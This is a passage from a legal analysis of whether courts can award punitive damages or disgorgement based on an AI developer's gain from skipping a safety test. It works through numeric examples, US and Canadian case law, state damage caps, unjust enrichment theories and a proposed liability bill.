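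### Where the smaller award does better

A developer that fears a very large award has more reason not to look for accidents it may have caused. Suppose a review of old test records has a 10% chance of uncovering an accident that the victims would otherwise never trace to the developer. The review exposes the developer to an expected payment of $50 million under scaled gain awards and $2 billion under harm-based awards. Either amount could discourage a review, so courts might need to reduce awards for developers that report their own accidents. A much smaller reduction would be enough under scaled gain awards.

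Courts may also hesitate to order a company to pay $20.01 billion, and the company may not have the money. But the harm-based award would still deter more than the smaller scaled gain award unless courts were extremely reluctant to impose it. If the developer could pay the full amount, the harm-based award would discourage it from skipping the test as long as courts imposed it in more than one in 40 of the cases where they would have imposed the scaled gain award. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, courts would have to impose it in more than one in 20 of those cases.

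According to Weil, if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, harm-based punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. In the running example, there are only 50 near misses per catastrophe, so $10 billion of insurance would cover only half of the catastrophic risk. The scaled gain award does not grow with the size of the catastrophe, so insurance would cover the award in full even if the possible harm were ten times larger.

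A developer's ability to pay damages in full matters when every option leaves some risk of catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He expects negligence liability to encourage the better programmes.

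Suppose courts require the comprehensive programme, and a developer without it has a 10% chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The table adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected losses from punitive damages and from bankruptcy after a catastrophe. It leaves out compensation for the near miss.

| Safety programme | No punitive damages | Scaled gain award | Harm-based award |
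|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 million | $250 million | $560 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $225 million | $575 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Without punitive damages, the basic programme is the cheapest, so negligence liability alone does not give the developer enough reason to choose the comprehensive one. Either kind of punitive award makes the comprehensive programme the cheapest. The awards differ in their effect on a developer that releases its system without the comprehensive programme anyway, perhaps because it cannot hire the staff to run it. The harm-based award would be $18 billion with the basic programme and $8 billion with the advanced one. Either would bankrupt the developer, so it saves money by choosing the basic programme. The scaled gain awards would be $1.9 billion and $1.5 billion. The developer can pay either, so the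 advanced programme costs it less overall.

But under harm-based awards, the developer can again make larger mistakes and still choose the comprehensive programme. If the developer thinks the chance of a near miss is 5%, it still chooses that programme under harm-based awards, but under scaled gain awards it chooses the advanced programme, which it expects to cost $150 million in total.

The smaller award also does less damage if courts overestimate the harm or gain on which it is based. Suppose courts wrongly hold 1% of careful developers liable, as in the earlier example, and also set every award ten times too high. A careful developer that could pay in full would then expect to lose $2 billion under harm-based awards, which is the system's whole lifetime profit in the running example, but only $50 million under scaled gain awards. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would expect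 to lose $100 million under harm-based awards, so the smaller award's advantage is greatest for the richest companies.

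## Whether courts can award the gain under present law

American courts can consider a wrongdoer's profit when they set punitive damages, and in some cases they can order the wrongdoer to give up the profit as a separate remedy, called disgorgement. Neither remedy would easily produce the $500 million scaled gain award in the running example. The Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victims' losses, and disgorgement normally covers only the profit itself, with nothing added to make up for the times when a wrongdoer never pays.

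### Profit as one factor among several

In *Pacific Mutual v. Haslip* (1991), an insurance agent in Alabama had defrauded customers by pocketing their premiums, and a jury made his company pay punitive damages. The US Supreme Court upheld the award, which was more than four times the compensatory damages. It also approved the factors Alabama's courts used to check whether an award was too large or too small, including how profitable the conduct had been and whether the award should take away that profit and leave the defendant worse off.

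Plaintiffs in a near-miss case could use this list to argue for either measure, because it also includes both the actual harm and the harm that was likely to result. But the list contains no formula for the award, such as dividing the profit by the probability of liability. Judges also weigh how blameworthy the defendant was, its finances, and any criminal penalties or other civil awards.

Evidence of profit does not guarantee that an award will stand, either. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), Alabama's highest court applied the same factors and found that the carmaker had profited by not telling buyers about repairs to new cars. The US Supreme Court still rejected the award of $2 million in punitive damages for a $4,000 loss.

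### State limits that rise with the profit

Many states cap punitive damages, and at least two of them raise the cap when the wrongdoer's profit is large. Alaska's statute normally caps them at the greater of three times the compensatory damages or $500,000. If the defendant acted for financial gain, and it or the person who made its policy decisions actually knew the adverse consequences, the cap is instead the greatest of four times the compensatory damages, four times the defendant's total gain, or $7 million. These figures come from the 2023 code, and Alaska Statutes' *Civil Damages and Apportionment of Fault* (2025) still lists the section.

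Kansas normally caps punitive damages at $5 million or the defendant's highest recent annual income, whichever is less. If the profit from the misconduct exceeds that cap, the cap rises to one and a half times the profit, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Trier of fact determines whether damages allowed*.

Florida also treats a financial motive as a reason for a higher cap, but does not base the cap on the gain. Florida Statutes' *Punitive damages; limitation* (2005) usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. The cap rises to four times the compensatory damages or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the defendant was motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain and its decision-makers knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and highly likely to injure someone. The version on FindLaw, current as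 of January 2025, sets the same limits.

The table applies each state's higher cap to the running example, assuming the victims sue together and the developer keeps its whole $50 million gain. The last column gives the probability of liability at which the developer would break even by skipping the test.

| State | Highest punitive award | Expected payment, with compensation | Break-even probability of liability |
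|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $200 million | $21 million | 24% |
| Kansas | $75 million | $8.5 million | 59% |
| Florida | $40 million | $5 million | 100% |

None of these awards would lead the developer to run the test, because it has only a 10% chance of having to pay. Florida's higher cap might not apply, because a 10% chance of a near miss is hard to describe as a high likelihood of injury. A developer that launched early partly to give customers a useful product could also deny that unreasonable gain was its only motive.

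A cap's wording can also matter if the near miss reduces the developer's profit. Kansas counts profit that the defendant "is expected to gain," so its cap could stay at $75 million even if the developer had to withdraw the system. Alaska lets a jury consider the expected gain when choosing an amount, but its cap depends on the gain the defendant received. If the developer's only gain before the withdrawal was the $10 million it saved on testing, Alaska's cap would fall from $200 million to $40 million.

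Separate lawsuits could allow a larger total. According to a note to the Kansas statute, a 2006 decision held that the cap applies separately to each case, even when a court tries several together. At $75 million each, seven cases could bring $525 million in punitive damages, more than the $490 million in the scaled gain award. But a Kansas judge may consider the deterrent effect of other awards for the same conduct, so the total might be much lower. Florida generally forbids a second punitive award for the same course of conduct, unless clear evidence shows that the earlier one was too small to punish the defendant.

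### Proving recklessness or worse

These caps matter only if the plaintiffs first show that the conduct deserves punishment. Alaska requires outrageous conduct or reckless indifference to another person's interests, and Kansas requires willful or wanton conduct, fraud or malice. Both states require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard of proof than for compensation.

This is a serious obstacle when experts disagree about the risk. In the running example, a jury could find the developer negligent if it thought the chance of catastrophe was probably above 0.005%. To find reckless indifference in Alaska, the jury would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had been indifferent to a sufficiently serious danger. A memo from the developer's engineers warning against skipping the test might be enough, but conflicting testimony from outside experts probably would not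 be.

Proof that the developer wanted to save money is no substitute for this evidence. RumbergerKirk's *Punitive damages 2023 the statute means what it says* describes a Florida lawsuit against a doctor accused of choosing a treatment mainly to increase his fee. An expert said the treatment fell "way outside" the accepted standard of care. The trial court allowed a claim for punitive damages, but an appeals court reversed because the evidence did not adequately show intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

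Whether a company owes punitive damages can also depend on who in the company made the decision. In *Haslip*, the Supreme Court accepted Alabama's rule that a company could owe punitive damages for an employee's fraud even if the company itself was not at fault, because the rule gives companies a strong incentive to supervise their staff. Kansas requires that the company authorised or ratified the conduct. Alaska accepts either of these, and also allows punitive damages if the employee was a manager acting within the job or if the company recklessly employed someone unfit. An executive's decision to launch without the test would probably satisfy the Kansas and Alaska rules, but a junior engineer forgetting a check probably would not. A gain-based punitive award would therefore give companies in those states little reason to supervise their engineers more closely.

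Alaska and Kansas both require a separate proceeding to set the amount of punitive damages, in which the court or jury can consider profit and the likelihood of serious harm. In Alaska, plaintiffs generally cannot demand evidence of the gain until the jury has decided to allow punitive damages, unless the evidence is relevant to another issue. Launch forecasts may qualify for this exception because they help show what the test would have cost the developer, and therefore whether skipping it was negligent.

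### The constitutional ratio

Even where a state has no cap, the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far larger than his policy covered. Utah's courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed maximum but said few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

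| Award in the running example | Punitive damages | Ratio to $10 million of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-only award | $50 million | 5 to 1 |
| Scaled gain award | $490 million | 49 to 1 |
| Harm-based award | $20 billion | 2,000 to 1 |

Both awards designed to deter the developer are far above the usual range. The gain-only award is within that range, but the developer would still profit from skipping the test.

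With a ratio of nine to one, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages and $10 million in compensation. Its expected payment would be $10 million, a fifth of its gain. In general, a nine-to-one limit can raise a developer's expected payment to at most ten times its expected compensation. This is enough for accidents that usually hurt people and lead to lawsuits, but too little for conduct whose main danger is a catastrophe that nobody could sue over.

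If the near miss caused more harm, say $50 million of compensable harm, the scaled gain award would come within a single-digit ratio. The total award would still be $500 million, of which $450 million would be punitive, nine times the compensation. The harm-based award would come within a single-digit ratio only if the near miss caused more than $2.2 billion of compensable harm. But the Court also said that when compensation is substantial, as it considered the Campbells' $1 million to be, punitive damages might have to be no larger than the compensation.

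The Court said higher ratios may be justified where "a particularly egregious act has resulted in only a small amount of economic damages," or where an injury is hard to detect. A near miss might qualify if the developer knowingly took a grave risk and hurt few people only by luck. If the $10 million of harm fell on 100 people, a court could also look at each person's $100,000 loss instead of the total. The scaled gain award would need a much smaller exception than the other award.

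### Arguments for exceeding the ratio

The Supreme Court has rejected an argument similar to the obvious justification for a ratio of 49 to 1, which is to divide the gain by the probability of liability. In *State Farm*, Utah's highest court had relied on testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one in 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court answered that the low chance of punishment had little to do with the actual harm to the Campbells. Plaintiffs in an AI case could cite the Court's exception for injuries that are hard to detect, but under that exception the Court allows a higher ratio without endorsing a multiplier.

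Plaintiffs might do better by arguing from the harm that could have happened, because the Court compares punitive damages with the actual *or potential* harm to the plaintiff. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), which Justice Ginsburg cited in her *State Farm* dissent, the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual damages. The ratio was only 10 to 1 when measured against what the plaintiffs would have lost if the defendant's scheme had succeeded.

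Suppose the near miss injured 100 people, all of whom would have died in the catastrophe, and a court valued each death at $10.5 million, as the families did in the Boeing case. The potential harm to the plaintiffs would be $1.05 billion. The scaled gain award of $490 million would be less than half of that, so on this view it would be constitutional. The harm-based award of $20 billion would still be 19 times the potential harm and probably would not be constitutional.

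The calculation changes greatly if the court discounts the potential loss by its probability. A 0.2% chance of losing $1.05 billion is an expected loss of $2.1 million. Adding this to the $10 million of actual harm lowers the ratio for the scaled gain award only from 49 to about 40. *TXO* also differs because the defendant there wanted its scheme to succeed, whereas an AI developer does not want a catastrophe.

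*State Farm* forbids courts to decide other people's hypothetical claims when they set punitive damages, so a court could not count the harm that the catastrophe would have done to people outside the lawsuit. This is a more direct problem for a harm-based award, which charges the developer for nearly $1 trillion of possible harm to those people. A gain-based award uses the developer's gain from the same decision that injured the plaintiffs.

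But the developer may have made most of that gain in other states. The Court held that a state generally may not punish a company for unlawful acts elsewhere, and may never punish it for conduct that was lawful where it took place. If only a tenth of the early-launch profit came from customers in the plaintiffs' state, the developer could argue that the rest should not count. The plaintiffs could answer that the developer made a single decision to skip the test, and that they want to punish only that decision. This answer would be stronger if the developer had made the decision in their state.

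Courts must also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, the Court contrasted the $145 million award with the most relevant penalty, which was $10,000. An AI developer could make the same comparison with California's SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far below $490 million. A legislature could weaken this argument by setting larger penalties for dangerous omissions, even if it did not change the law on punitive damages.

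### A separate penalty for the profit

In *Retributive Damages* (2009), the law professor Dan Markel defended punitive damages as a way for society to condemn reckless or malicious conduct. He proposed basing the punishment on how blameworthy the conduct was and adding a separate amount to ensure that the wrongdoer did not keep a profit.

This would make an award easier to explain. Suppose a jury thought the developer deserved a $20 million punishment for its recklessness. With the $10 million of compensation, the developer would pay $30 million and keep $20 million of its gain, so a further $20 million would remove the rest. If a court counted only the $20 million punishment when it applied the ratio, the result would be 2 to 1.

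Courts might not accept that split, since the extra payment would also be meant to deter. The split would not solve the main problem either, because the developer would pay this $50 million only one time in ten. To deter the developer, the separate amount would have to bring the total back to $500 million.

### Disgorgement after *Liu* and *Sripetch*

If the constitutional limits concern punishment, a court might try to avoid them by ordering disgorgement instead. Recent Supreme Court decisions about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show how far that remedy extends.

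For years the SEC sometimes sought more than a wrongdoer's net profit and sent the money to the Treasury. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the agency could obtain disgorgement as an equitable remedy, a kind that judges traditionally granted to prevent unfairness. But Baker and Erroll (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* that the Court limited it to the wrongdoer's net profits, awarded for victims, so that it would not become a punishment. In 2021, Congress expressly authorised the SEC to seek disgorgement.

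In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the SEC need not prove that investors lost money (discussed in National Law Review's *No Losses, No Problem*, 2026). Cadigan and colleagues explain that it is enough that the wrongdoer interfered with investors' legally protected interests and gained by doing so. The Court relied on cases going back to the early 1900s. In one of them, a man who charged tourists to see a cave that ran partly under his neighbour's land had to hand over a third of his profits.

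The decision helps plaintiffs who have trouble proving a loss, but it keeps the limits from *Liu*. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the SEC can still recover only net profits that resulted from violating investors' protected interests. The Court also left open whether the agency may seek disgorgement when it cannot feasibly give the money to investors.

The limit to net profits would keep the award from deterring the developer in the running example. As with a gain-only award, the developer's expected payment would be only $6 million, including compensation. A court could not raise the $50 million to $500 million to account for the cases in which nobody sues, because the other $450 million would not be profit from the wrong.

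Combining remedies would still leave the developer's expected payment below its gain. Suppose a court awarded the victims $10 million in compensation, $90 million in punitive damages and the developer's $50 million gain. With a 10% probability of liability, the developer's expected payment would be $15 million. It would still skip the test unless it thought the probability of liability was at least one in three. A court might also refuse to award both compensation and disgorgement to the same victims.

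Disgorgement could be enough if the developer were almost certain to have to pay. For example, regulators might audit every release and find every skipped test, so the developer would have to pay even without a near miss.

### Whether a jury must decide

Justice Thomas agreed with the result in *Sripetch* but argued that SEC disgorgement is now a legal remedy instead of an equitable one. He thought that it more closely resembled the restitution courts of law used to order, and that Congress had reclassified it in 2021. If he is right, the Constitution entitles defendants to a jury trial. Cadigan and colleagues report that lower courts disagree and that the question may soon reach the Supreme Court.

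A jury trial would make disgorgement slower and less predictable, and remove one of its advantages over punitive damages. But it would not prevent a legislature from creating a larger, openly punitive remedy, because juries already decide most claims for punitive damages. However, a statute that ordered developers to pay ten times their gain could no longer be defended as disgorgement, and a court would probably examine it as a penalty.

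The SEC's own power would rarely reach a skipped safety test. If a developer falsely told investors that it had run the test and then sold shares at a higher price, the SEC could seek the profit from the deception, which might be much more or much less than $50 million. A developer that told investors nothing false might have committed no securities violation, and so have no profit for the SEC to seek, however dangerous its decision was to the public.

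### Profiting from a risk that harmed nobody

The people injured in a near miss would have to rely on private law instead. A Canadian case shows why they could not generally recover a developer's gain just because the developer had exposed them to danger. In *Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babcock* (2020), plaintiffs in Newfoundland and Labrador sued over video lottery machines they called deceptive and addictive. They sought the operator's profits without having to prove that individual players had been harmed.

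The Supreme Court of Canada struck out their claim. It held that disgorgement is a remedy for a completed wrong and cannot create a wrong. Carelessness becomes the wrong of negligence only when it causes damage, so a person who was put in danger but not hurt has no negligence claim, even if the careless party profited.

This is consistent with *Sripetch*. The neighbour with the cave had a right to exclude people from his land, and the cave's operator violated it whether or not the neighbour lost money. Someone who narrowly escapes a careless driver has no comparable right to be free from danger. Under the same distinction, people injured in a near miss would have a completed negligence claim, but the far larger number who might have died in a catastrophe would not.

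Plaintiffs who seek a developer's profit would have to connect it to the violation of their rights. In the cave case, the operator earned money by taking tourists through his neighbour's property. An AI developer that skips a test earns the $50 million whether or not an accident follows, so a court that looked for profit from the injury itself would find none. The court could award the $50 million if it treated skipping the test and causing the injury as one wrong, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade it to extend disgorgement to ordinary carelessness.

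### Unjust enrichment claims against technology companies

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think American law is flexible enough for such extensions. They argue that courts can use the law of unjust enrichment to take away the profits social media platforms earn by recommending harmful content. The doctrine covers many kinds of undeserved benefit. A person who receives a payment by mistake must usually return it, and in an 1889 New York case, a man who had poisoned his grandfather could not keep his inheritance.

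Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose three kinds of claim, which would make a platform give up profits from showing job or housing advertisements in illegally discriminatory ways, from exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, and from promoting content that causes serious harm to society. The first is the easiest to defend because the discrimination is already illegal. For the third, a court would have to decide for itself that the profit was unjust. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that this should require more than a feeling of discomfort, and would let courts work out the standard case by case.

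Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's closest example to a skipped safety test is Facebook's conduct before the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021. In an article for Lawfare, they write that Facebook introduced safeguards before the 2020 election and removed many of them soon afterwards. In early December, while posts calling for violence were spreading, it broke up the team responsible for election integrity. They give three reasons to consider Facebook's profits unjust: it knew what its recommendation system promoted, it removed existing safeguards, and the potential risks were great and the outcome harmful.

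An AI developer that disabled a monitoring tool despite internal warnings might meet all three conditions after a near miss. The plaintiffs would not have to estimate how much harm the catastrophe would have done. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think the plaintiffs also would not have to prove that the company caused the harm, which would help when an accident involves a developer, a user and several other companies.

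This last claim is hard to reconcile with the cases behind *Sripetch*, which required the profit to come from violating the plaintiff's rights. If nobody has to show whom the company wronged, a court cannot easily decide who is entitled to the money. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that "at the expense of another" does not require a loss. But the neighbour with the cave lost nothing and still had a right violated. The public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe is much harder to turn into one person's right to a developer's profits.

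Fault is another difficulty. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan note that courts more readily take the whole profit from a wrongdoer, and the American Law Institute's Restatement, which they quote, allows this for a "conscious wrongdoer." A developer that knowingly ignored a serious danger might fit that description, but one that carelessly underestimated the danger might not. The plaintiffs would then need much the same evidence as for punitive damages and could recover only a tenth of the scaled gain award.

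The profit can also be small. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan cite a *Wired* finding that Facebook's parent company earned at least $30.3 million in under four years from advertisements placed by accounts it later removed for coordinated deception. Facebook's advertising revenue was about $17.4 billion in the first quarter of 2020 alone. Taking away the $30.3 million could still remove the incentive to tolerate these accounts if the company always had to pay, but not if it usually avoided paying.

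Unjust enrichment claims have fared badly in lawsuits against AI developers, though the cases have not concerned safety tests. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed such a claim by authors against Meta because federal copyright law displaced it. The next year another California judge dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI because the authors had not alleged that the company obtained a benefit from them by fraud, mistake, coercion or request. In 2026 a jury also rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI.

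The copyright decisions have little bearing on a claim by someone an AI system injures, since copyright law would not displace that claim. But the reasoning in the OpenAI case could be a problem, because someone hurt in a near miss may never have given the developer anything, and the developer did not save its $50 million by deceiving or coercing that person.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes use the word "disgorgement" for an order to destroy an AI model, which is a different remedy from making the developer pay over its gain. In 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. The company had to delete the models it had developed from users' photos, but it did not have to pay over what those models had earned.

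The cost of a deletion order depends on the model's future value, which may have little to do with the gain from the wrong. Suppose the system in the running example has earned $500 million of its $2 billion lifetime profit when the near miss happens. If the developer had to delete the system and could not replace it, the developer would lose the remaining $1.5 billion. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $150 million, three times the gain from skipping the test.

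But the developer might have to withdraw a dangerous system anyway, and then a deletion order would cost it little. It might also be able to rebuild a safe version for $100 million, which would reduce the expected loss to $10 million. Deletion removes a model that is still dangerous, which no payment can do. But if running the missing test would make the model safe, deleting the model would destroy a useful product for no benefit beyond deterrence.

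Everalbum built its models with photos it should not have used in that way. A developer that skipped a safety test before releasing a model may still have built the model lawfully, so a court would need a different reason to order its destruction.

### What new legislation proposes

A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties by enacting a gain-based remedy. It could define the gain to include profit from launching early, say who may claim it, and allow courts to divide it by the probability of liability. Companies would have clearer notice of what they might owe, and fair notice is one of the Supreme Court's reasons for limiting punitive damages. The amount would still have to satisfy due process.

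Recent proposals have focused on other remedies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It summarises a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. The summary mentions no award based on the developer's gain.

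The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The $10 million near miss in the running example would not normally qualify. The harm can come from a single event or add up over any 12-month period, so a model that caused 100 accidents in a year, each with $10 million of property damage, would reach the threshold.

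Strict liability could work well for harm just above the threshold, because a large developer could pay $1 billion. After the $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer would be liable for all the harm under the bill, but victims would still collect nothing. The bill leaves negligence and other existing claims in place, so victims of a near miss would still have to seek the developer's gain under current state and constitutional rules.
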